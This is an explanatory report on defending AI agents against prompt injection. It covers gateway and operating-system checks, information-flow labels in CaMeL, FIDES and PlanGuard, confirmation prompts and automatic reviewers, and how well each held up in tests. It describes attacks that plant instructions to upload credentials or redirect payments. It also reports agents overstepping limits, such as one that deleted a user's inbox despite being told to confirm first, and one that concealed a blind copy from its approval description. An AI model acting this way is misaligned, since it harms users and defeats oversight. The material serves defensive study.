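A gateway lets an organisation apply one policy to many agents, including agents whose developers forgot to add checks. The Agentic AI Foundation oversees the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, and describes how GitHub uses a gateway for its automated workflows. An agent can see only the tools on the gateway's list. Its ordinary connection to GitHub is read-only, and changes go through a separate job with its own permissions. This separation limits the damage from a planted ticket, unless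 the two jobs share files that carry an attack from one to the other, as they did at Cline.

The operating system is the hardest layer for a program to avoid, because programs need it to open files, start other programs and use the network. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which checks an agent's actions at this level on Linux. It derives permissions from the user's request and adds a list of approved sites and folders. Argus holds certain actions, including sending data over the network and changing files outside the agent's working folder, until it has checked them. A language model judges cases the simpler rules do not settle, and Argus blocks any action that nothing authorises.

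In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a software project, and a file contains a planted instruction to upload a cloud credential. Argus lets the agent edit the project and download software from an approved site. It stops the upload because the user's request mentions neither the credential nor its destination. It ends only the program attempting the upload, so the agent can keep working on the test.

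In tests where four models ran real commands, Argus stopped 74.1% of attacks on average, with a range of 61.1% to 100% across models. The agents' measured usefulness stayed between 96.8% and 98.4%. These results are weaker than those for ToolFence and SARA on AgentDojo, but the attacks were different and included some that simulated tools could not reproduce.

Operating-system controls are poorly suited to checking who receives a payment. Argus, for example, controls access to files, programs and network addresses. If the user's task involves a payment service, a payment to the right account and one to an attacker's account both go through the same permitted network address.

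| Place | What the check can cover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The owner's request, the tool and its arguments | Actions by programs that the agent starts |
| Gateway | Calls from every agent connected through it | Local actions and direct connections to other services |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections, whichever tool the agent used | A wrong recipient in a request to a permitted service |

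An agent that can only send payments may need only a check in the application or gateway. One that can also run commands needs operating system limits too, because otherwise it could bypass the payment check.

### What do protocol rules and official guidance require?

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (revision of 28 July 2026) makes authorization optional. Where a service uses it, the agent's software must send an access token, a digital pass, with every web request. The service must confirm that the token is meant for it and must not accept or pass on any other. This prevents a token for one service from giving access to another.

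A token also has scopes, which are broad permissions such as reading files. The rules allow, but do not require, a service to demand different scopes depending on a request's arguments, such as an additional permission for large refunds. If a valid token includes permission to change a payout account, the service would therefore accept a planted instruction as readily as the owner's request, unless it also checked the new account.

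The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is stricter in some respects. It requires services that offer tools to validate all inputs, limit how often agents can call them, and have "proper access controls", though it leaves much of what counts as "proper" to the developer. It recommends, but does not require, that the user confirm a sensitive action before it runs.

The same document gives advice similar to Hardy's point about the compiler. A service may give an agent an identifier for a shopping basket, which the agent includes in later calls. If the service identifies its callers, the document treats this identifier as a name, not a capability, so the service should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. Otherwise, anyone who learned the identifier could use the basket.

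The July revision did not change this division of responsibility. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it mainly refined existing login and token rules and added no fundamentally new authorization concepts. The foundation separately advises services to check ownership on every call and to enforce limits somewhere they control, rather than relying on the agent to stay within them.

The draft *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, February 2026) proposes a common format for sending a tool call's details to a separate policy service before the tool runs. The details include who is making the request, what the action is and what it would affect. With this format, a gateway could check arguments for many tools without a custom connection for each one. Each business would still have to write its own policy.

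The security organisation OWASP (2025) lists ten main risks for AI agents. According to Microsoft's summary, *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, one is the misuse of legitimate tools, for instance when an attacker manipulates a tool's output or an agent combines tools unsafely. OWASP's advice includes giving each tool only the permissions it needs, a limit on how often it can be used, and a list of outside addresses it may contact. The guidance is voluntary, but OWASP says Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to its earlier work on agent threats or build it into their products.

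## Can a system track whose words shaped an action?

ToolFence can refuse a payment because it records which document the account number came from. Information-flow control extends this record to everything an agent handles. Software outside the model labels each value with its source, works out labels for new values from existing labels, and checks the labels against a policy before each action. Planted text cannot directly change the labels, even if it changes what the model proposes.

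### The least trusted source decides

The simplest scheme has two labels, 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted. The owner's request gets 0 and a stranger's email gets 1. When software or a model computes a value z from two inputs, x and y, the new value takes the less trusted label of the two:

L(z) = max(L(x), L(y))

Each primitive states how much trust it requires. Let R be the highest label that the policy accepts for the decision to use a tool, f, and for each of its arguments, a₁ to aₙ. The call runs only if

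L(f) ≤ R(f) and L(aᵢ) ≤ R(aᵢ) for every argument

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) state a more general form of the rule that allows any number of labels.

Suppose Ines asks her agent to send her boiler warranty to the address in the installer's email. The policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts any document, because people often forward material they did not write.

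| Part of the call | Source | Label | Highest label accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Ines's request | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Document | Ines's request and her own folder | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 | Passes |
| Recipient | Ines's request and the email | max(0, 1) = 1 | 0 | Fails |

The software blocks the call even though Ines requested it. It would also block a call using a stranger's address planted in the same email, and it can't distinguish the two calls by their labels.

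One solution is to find better evidence for the label. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. If the installer wants the warranty sent to the address the email came from, the software could reasonably label that address 0, while an address typed in the body would keep the label 1.

The system can also label the warranty with the people who may read it. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ines, Marek and the installer may read one file, but only Ines and Marek may read another, the agent may not send the installer a summary of both. A policy could then let the agent send the warranty to any address on the warranty's list of readers, even if the agent found the address in an untrusted email. This limits what an attacker can gain by planting an address, since the attacker's own address would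 not be on the list.

The rule becomes much harder to apply once a language model reads the email. The model's output can depend on anything in its context, so the cautious choice is to give every output the least trusted label in that context. One message from a stranger then makes all the agent's later proposals untrusted, even those unrelated to the message. When every proposal has the same label, the labels no longer help decide which ones to allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion".

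### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models so that the one choosing actions never reads strangers' text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, adds labels to this design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, and Ines's request shows how they work together.

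A planning model receives the request but none of her emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the installer's email, extract an address, find the warranty and send it to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the format the program specifies. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record its sources and who may read it, and does not pass it to the planning model. Before the sending step, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

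If the email also contains an instruction to unlock the front door, nothing happens, because the program has no unlocking step and the model that read the instruction has no tools. But the email can still make this second model return the attacker's address instead of the installer's. Separating the models protects the choice of action but not the values used in it, such as the address, which the tags and policy are meant to protect.

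Because the program exists before any tool runs, software can also check it in advance, and Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that does this. In their example, a plan takes Bob's address from the messages in a chat channel and then writes to him, which would break a rule against messaging untrusted recipients. The extension can reject the plan and send the planning model an explanation so that the model can try a different one.

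Planning in advance makes some tasks harder. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers therefore need to describe the format of each tool's output beforehand, which it describes as a modest, one-time job.

The policy checks reduce task completion far more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them with the checks off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, completion fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. The runs without checks still used CaMeL's two-model design, so they do not measure how an unprotected agent would have performed. With so few tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way.

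In the same tests, five of 622 completed attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. The checks seem to have added little security for such a large drawback. One reason is that in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain, so separating the two models was generally enough to stop the attack. The checks may matter more against an attacker who knew about CaMeL, who would concentrate on the remaining third, where the plan already included a suitable action and only a value had to change.

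*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The testers had designed a competing system and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup, which may have lowered its score. CaMeL does worst on tasks where each step depends on what the agent has just found out. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% on AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, and attributes it to CaMeL's inability to go beyond the initial request.

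### How do FIDES and PlanGuard differ from CaMeL?

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner keep making decisions as it works. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass that name to another tool, or have a second model that has no tools answer a question about the text. The planner can also read the text itself, but from then on its context is untrusted and the policy blocks many actions.

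Restricting the second model's answers can avoid that choice. Suppose the owner asks the agent to look through three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner needs only a yes or no on whether one of them requests a meeting, so the software can force the second model to answer yes or no. A planted message can make that answer wrong, but the answer can't contain a new instruction. A policy can therefore accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from the same source.

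Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on GPT-4o without these forced answers. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in each part of AgentDojo without an attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
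| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The second row shows the effect of label explosion on an agent that reads everything. FIDES recovers part of the loss in three of the four areas, but switching to it from the ordinary agent would still mean losing nearly half the banking tasks. In travel, many of the tools may run in an untrusted context, so hiding the text only made the work harder. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored values. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

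The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as a call that the policy had blocked. They also labeled fields generously, marking as untrusted every kind that at least one attack in the benchmark used. A real business would have to decide which fields to distrust without seeing the attacks first.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) checks an agent's actions against a plan rather than labeling values. A planner that reads only the owner's request lists the expected actions, while an ordinary agent reads outside text and does the work. Software allows a proposed action that exactly matches the list and blocks any tool that is not listed. If the tool is right but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

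In 1,054 test cases, PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The original rate was high partly because Gong and Deng instructed the agent to obey any command in a tool's output. The exact rules alone also stopped every attack, but they wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the tests and 38% in the other. Adding the judge reduced wrongful blocks to 1.49% overall.

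Gong and Deng attribute the zero to the planner's isolation, which keeps planted text from affecting the list. This is convincing for tools that are not on the list but less so for arguments. The planner cannot list an address that appears only in an email, so Ines's request would go to the judge. The judge also receives the agent's stated reasoning, which the email may have influenced.

| System | What the component that chooses actions reads | What checks an address taken from an email |
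|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The owner's request | Software, using the address's tags |
| FIDES | The request, trusted data and any outside text it opens | Software, using the address's label |
| PlanGuard | The request and all the outside text | A language model |

### Supplying a value or choosing the action

All three designs depend on distinguishing outside text that supplies a value for an action the owner has already chosen from outside text that determines the action itself. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The transfer can't happen until the agent looks up the number with a banking tool, so the tool's output shapes the action, but the user still chose Alice. If a tool's output instead leads the agent to pay Mallory, outside text has determined the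 recipient.

How much a value can determine the action depends on how general the tool is. If Ines's controller has a separate tool for setting the boiler, a number from an email can only make the house warmer or cooler. But if it has one general tool that takes any device and command as arguments, an email that supplies "front door" and "unlock" in effect determines the action. Narrow tools therefore make labels more useful, because a policy can accept an untrusted temperature without accepting an untrusted device.

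### Can influence stand in for permission?

Some guards try to detect attacks by measuring how strongly outside text influenced a proposed action. One method removes each source from the context in turn and measures how much less likely the model is to propose the action. If removing a web page lowers that likelihood more than removing the user's request does, the guard treats the action as suspicious.

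Ahad and colleagues tested whether this kind of score separates authorized actions from unauthorized ones. They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In each case, they kept the user's permission, the action and its intended effect the same, and changed only whether one necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They computed the scores with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B. Because the code for the scoring method was not available, they reconstructed it from the published description.

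Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. The score, where lower means more suspicious, fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. With the cutoff at zero, the source alone could change the guard's decision in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from allowing the action to flagging it.

The score did contain useful information, since it fell further on average when the researchers changed the action to an unauthorized one, such as paying Mallory (by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma). But the harmless change of source shifted the score more. A cutoff low enough to avoid flagging any legitimate action caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

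AgentWatcher is a guard that uses a language model to judge the text that influenced an action against rules. It worked fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, so a stranger could get a legitimate action flagged just by arguing against it. In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, it reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but reduced task completion from 60% to 28%.

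AttriGuard predicts what the agent would do if outside text had less control over it. It allows actions that match the prediction and reviews those that don't. It blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The review blocked a larger share of the unauthorized actions it received, but 57.5% of all unauthorized actions matched the prediction and skipped review, compared with 29.2% of authorized ones.

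Such guards can still help despite these results. In complete runs of 14 tasks with contradictory outside text, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%, because agents usually went on to do what the user wanted after an unauthorized action was blocked. Ahad and colleagues used constructed cases and one fixed contradictory instruction, so their figures do not show how often the problem occurs in practice or how well a determined attacker would do.

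Labels record where data came from rather than how much it influenced an action, but a crude policy can make the same mistake with them. If the software labelled the looked-up account number as untrusted, a rule that every recipient must be trusted would block the transfer to Alice. Somebody still has to decide which sources may supply account numbers for this task.

### "Do what this email asks"

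Sometimes the user lets someone else choose what the agent does. Willison's example was a request to update a to-do list with the action items in Julia's latest email. This case is still fairly easy, because the user has chosen the action and Julia supplies only the entries. If the user asks the agent to carry out the items, Julia chooses the actions as well, and a planner that never reads her email cannot determine them in advance.

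Refusing every such request would make agents much less useful. Costa and colleagues found that in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. In the extreme case, the user tells the agent to follow any instructions in some outside text without conditions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes this case from the threats SARA is designed to stop.

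Suppose Marek emails Ines to ask for the hall light on, the boiler at 18 degrees and the front door unlocked on Friday, and Ines tells her agent to do what the email asks. All three choices have the label 1. If the policy accepts 1 for the light and the boiler but requires 0 for the door, the agent can carry out the first two requests and refuse the third, or ask Ines about it. Ines has delegated some of her authority without judging the email herself, and someone who had forged it could turn on the light and set the boiler but not unlock the door.

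This works if the designer has a short list of low-risk actions. FIDES similarly lets the second model pick from a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. But the menu has to be short. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without policy checks, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and an attack succeeded twice because instructions in the file could again trigger any tool.

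For higher-risk actions, someone has to raise the email's label from untrusted to trusted, which researchers call endorsement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets the user do this. In its example, an email contains ten tasks that each need a trusted decision, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The paper's planner, Prudentia, also has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. On o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

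One endorsement covers everything in the email, however, including a line the user has overlooked. Ten approvals would at least show each action separately.

In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planner makes the endorsement instead, before it reads any outside text. For example, it can authorize a certain file to direct a payment, based on the owner's request. Removing this option reduced completion of the banking tasks from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

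With endorsement, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The owner had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it could not have paid a genuine bill in that file either. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL team's own evaluation was also of this kind, and the team had classed it as outside the threats CaMeL was meant to address.

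No label can settle this case, because the owner did give the file authority over the payment. A limit on the amount or a list of approved accounts would still help, since neither depends on who chose the payment.

### What do the guarantees cover?

Designers of these systems often describe them as provably secure. The proofs are valuable because they don't rely on a list of known attacks, but they hold only under certain assumptions. Costa and colleagues assume that the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the tools themselves are trustworthy, and that the data is labeled correctly. Their proof for confidential data covers information the agent sends directly, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books an appointment only when a medical result is bad, the booking reveals the result even if the agent never sends it.

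In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used proof-checking software to examine 25 small agent designs. Each proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if planted text cannot make it reveal anything to the attacker that the imaginary one would not.

Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard, whatever its plan, if it permanently loses every tool a planted instruction could use no later than when it first reads outside text. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that the attacker sees only the calls the agent makes, not their timing. Removing the tools even slightly later can leave time for a leak. However, an agent that has lost its email tool cannot reply to the email it has just read.

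Dongol's definition concerns leaks, so it does not cover a planted instruction that opens a window without revealing anything. An action the owner did not authorize can also satisfy the definition. If an assistant sends Ines's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a planted instruction to send the calendar reveals only what a genuine request would have revealed. An agent that refuses every call also counts as secure under this definition, so task completion needs a separate test.

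The software also has to follow the rules the proof describes. Garby and colleagues found places in CaMeL's interpreter where a label could disappear, making untrusted or secret data look safe. They wrote Randori in a language whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof, which rules out that kind of error in the parts the proof covers.

None of these proofs establishes that a value is correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. A planted instruction can make the summary empty, and a policy that allows untrusted text in the message will let the empty summary through. Kolluri and colleagues add that a model can misread a request or invent a detail even without an attacker.

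A permitted source can also supply false information, as with the forged bill that ToolFence would accept. If someone takes over the installer's mailbox and sends Ines a bill with a new account number, the agent can pay the thief even if every label is accurate.

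## When does asking a person to confirm help?

Asking a person to confirm helps when the person has information that the system lacks. Ines might stop the payment to the thief who took over the installer's mailbox, because she may remember that the installer uses a different bank. The train drivers in Taiwan had no such information, so they braked for a false alarm.

A confirmation request must reach someone with authority over the action, through a channel that the sender of the original message does not control (an out-of-band channel). The request must show the actual action and its arguments, and the answer must authorise only that action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) condense these requirements into two conditions: taking over the agent must not be enough to produce an approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs.

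In the Alexa versus Alexa study, the spoken "yes" failed the first condition because it came from the attacker. Google's added confirmations failed the second condition when Gemini treated an ordinary reply as consent to something else.

Software outside the model also has to block the action until the person confirms. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

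The agent should not write the description that the person reads before confirming. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, an agent emails a report to the user's boss, as requested, but adds a blind copy to a stranger and doesn't mention the copy in its description. The researchers had 15 language models act as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read a card that separate software had built from the tool call. Across the tests, such cards raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

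In these tests, asking for confirmation on a second device had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own machine. A second device would matter more if an attacker controlled the whole machine, including the prompt.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar card into a web browser. The browser takes the recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit, shows them outside the web page, and submits the form only if the user approves. It checks the action again right before carrying it out, in case the page has changed. Attacks succeeded 68 to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. The card blocked no legitimate actions. But both this study and the one by Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers, so they show what a good card makes possible, not how often people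 read it.

### An approval tied to one payment

European payment law offers a working model for confirmation, called dynamic linking. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires a payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The approval code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates it. Providers can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

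In a simple design, the bank computes

code = F(k, amount, payee, transaction number)

where k is a secret key and F is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. Suppose Ines's agent prepares a payment of €240 to the installer. The bank sends the amount, the payee and the code to her phone, and she enters the code to approve the payment. If the agent then submits a different account number, the bank's calculation gives a different code and the bank refuses the payment. The transaction number prevents anyone from using the code again for a second, identical payment.

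The code can't show that Ines owes the money. If the thief's account number was in the bill from the start, her phone displays that number and the code matches it. She is unlikely to recognise a wrong account number, so a notice that she has never paid this account before would probably help more.

The same link can protect other actions:

| Action | What the approval should specify | Changes that should cancel it |
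|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | The lock, one opening, and a time limit of a few minutes | A different door, a second opening or a later time |
| Sending a message | Every recipient, including hidden copies, the text and the attachments | An added recipient, an edited line or a different file with the same name |
| Publishing software | The version, the registry and a fingerprint computed from the package | Any change to the package, the version or the registry |

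The system that performs the action has to require the approval. Cline's intruder had a token that was enough to publish a release, so a confirmation prompt in Cline's own software would have made no difference. The registry would have had to reject any package whose fingerprint a maintainer had not approved. Maintainers can't judge a package by its fingerprint, so the prompt should also list what has changed since the last version.

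### Do people read what they approve?

Even an accurate confirmation prompt can leave out what the user needs to know to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request shows the correct recipient but not what the report contains.

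The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
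| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

People at work see far more harmless requests and have other things to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts in its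 product.

Warnings help only some people notice an attack. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. Of those shown a fixed notice, 8.6% spotted a risk, compared with 20% of those who saw persistent reminders and 25% of those who got alerts that interrupted them. Interruptions helped most when checking was easy. They raised the share who spotted a risk from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because it had shown them warnings.

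### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March. Such high rates may be a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get so many requests, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

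Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless ones that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of harmless requests because they want the work done differently. A user who catches every dangerous request would approve 96.9% of all requests, and one who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would approve 97.0%. The testers' low catch rate is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate is.

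Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Many may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, though.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Because these answers are self-reported, they may overstate how careful people are. Some of the practitioners interviewed had sensible reasons to check less carefully, such as working in an isolated environment or having backups.

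Earlier research on browser warnings also had mixed results. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 9% to 70.2% of them, depending on the browser and the kind of warning. Akhawe and Felt point out that a user who continues may have ignored the warning or decided it was a false alarm.

Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked over 6,000 users about warnings as they appeared and found that people ignored them for many reasons, none dominant. Habit also plays a part. Ebert et al. (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, describe a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a warning began to weaken the second time they saw it.

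Prompts can also give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without explaining what the script would do. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval.

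### Asking only when the answer matters

One remedy is to ask only about costly or irreversible actions. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, c the chance that the person catches it if it is, L the loss, and T the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

p × c × L > T

Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a $5,000 loss, and reading a confirmation prompt takes half a minute of someone's time, worth $0.50. If the person catches 17% of harmful actions, each prompt prevents an average of $0.85 in losses. If that rate falls to 5% after many prompts, each one prevents only $0.25, which is less than the cost of the person's time. Unnecessary prompts can therefore make the important ones less useful.

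In automatic mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files within a project folder without a check because developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.

#### Standing permissions

A standing permission covers a series of actions. European law allows one approval for a batch of payments, but the European Banking Authority says the approval must be specific to the total amount and the payees. An agent's permission could likewise cover refunds to five named customers, up to $500 in total, until Friday. This would stop a run of small refunds that each pass a per-payment limit.

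People often give agents broad permission to run commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for allowing commands, and most of these rules let the agent run almost anything.

Some people avoid deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day, in sessions that took about 11 minutes on average. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions. Another group, who first set rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action, blocked 39.6%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

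Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. All 31 people in the group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight allowed the call. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

Permissions should also expire. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) studied how long a browser should remember a user's decision to ignore a warning. Asking again too soon annoys the user, but never asking again can make one mistake permanent.

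#### Delay and undo

A delay gives the owner time to cancel an action before it takes effect. A bank could hold the first payment to a new account for a day and notify Ines on her phone. Cline's altered release was available for about eight hours, so a one-day hold might have let the staff find it before anyone installed it. The hold would also delay an urgent security fix.

Holding a payment or message is safer than relying on undo, because the recipient may withdraw the money or read the message before the action is undone. Undo works well for edited files with good backups, but it can't make a leaked password secret again, and relocking a door doesn't remove someone who has already entered.

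With a delay, the action also goes ahead if the owner doesn't respond, so the safeguard fails if the owner misses the notice. For a large payment, canceling unless the owner approves is safer. None of the user studies described here measured how often people use a delay to stop a harmful action.

### Can software review actions instead?

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

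Claude Code's automatic reviewer is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so planted text can't address it directly. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking. A second stage then reconsiders the actions that the first stage flagged. In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed, out of 52 | Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
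|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer much less disruptive but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code does not necessarily authorise overwriting its history.

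In the August test, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943. This is a good argument for using automatic review for routine work, and Anthropic made automatic review the default on most individual and team plans.

It is weaker evidence about someone who carefully examines a single large payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Even after improvements, its reviewer missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12%. A fixed list of payees would be more dependable for payments, because it blocks any other account however the request is worded.

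### Confirmation without a screen

Many of these designs assume the user can read a screen. Someone who is blind or can't hold a phone may rely on a voice assistant for both the request and the confirmation. A spoken "yes" in the same room is accessible, but anyone who can make the request by sound can also give that answer.

The bank could use a separate route to confirm a payment by calling the number it has on file, reading out the amount and payee, and accepting an answer only during that call. EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* describes another option, a text message containing the payment details and the code. This needs no banking app, and a phone can read the message aloud. Someone nearby might hear the code, but it would work for only that payment, whereas an overheard PIN might work for many.

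An attacker who started the payment might be able to complete it just by hearing the code. The phone should therefore read out the details first and give the code only after the user responds on the phone itself, by pressing a key or using an adapted switch.

Spoken prompts also need to be short, because a listener can't glance back at an account number. A bank could begin with "€240 to an account you have never paid" and offer the full details on request. The user studies described here tested prompts on screens, so they don't show how well people judge spoken ones.

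With the bank's help, someone who can't use a second device could set up standing permissions, such as weekly limits for a few regular payees. The assistant could then make ordinary payments by voice, and the bank would hold any unusual payment until it had reached the person in another way.
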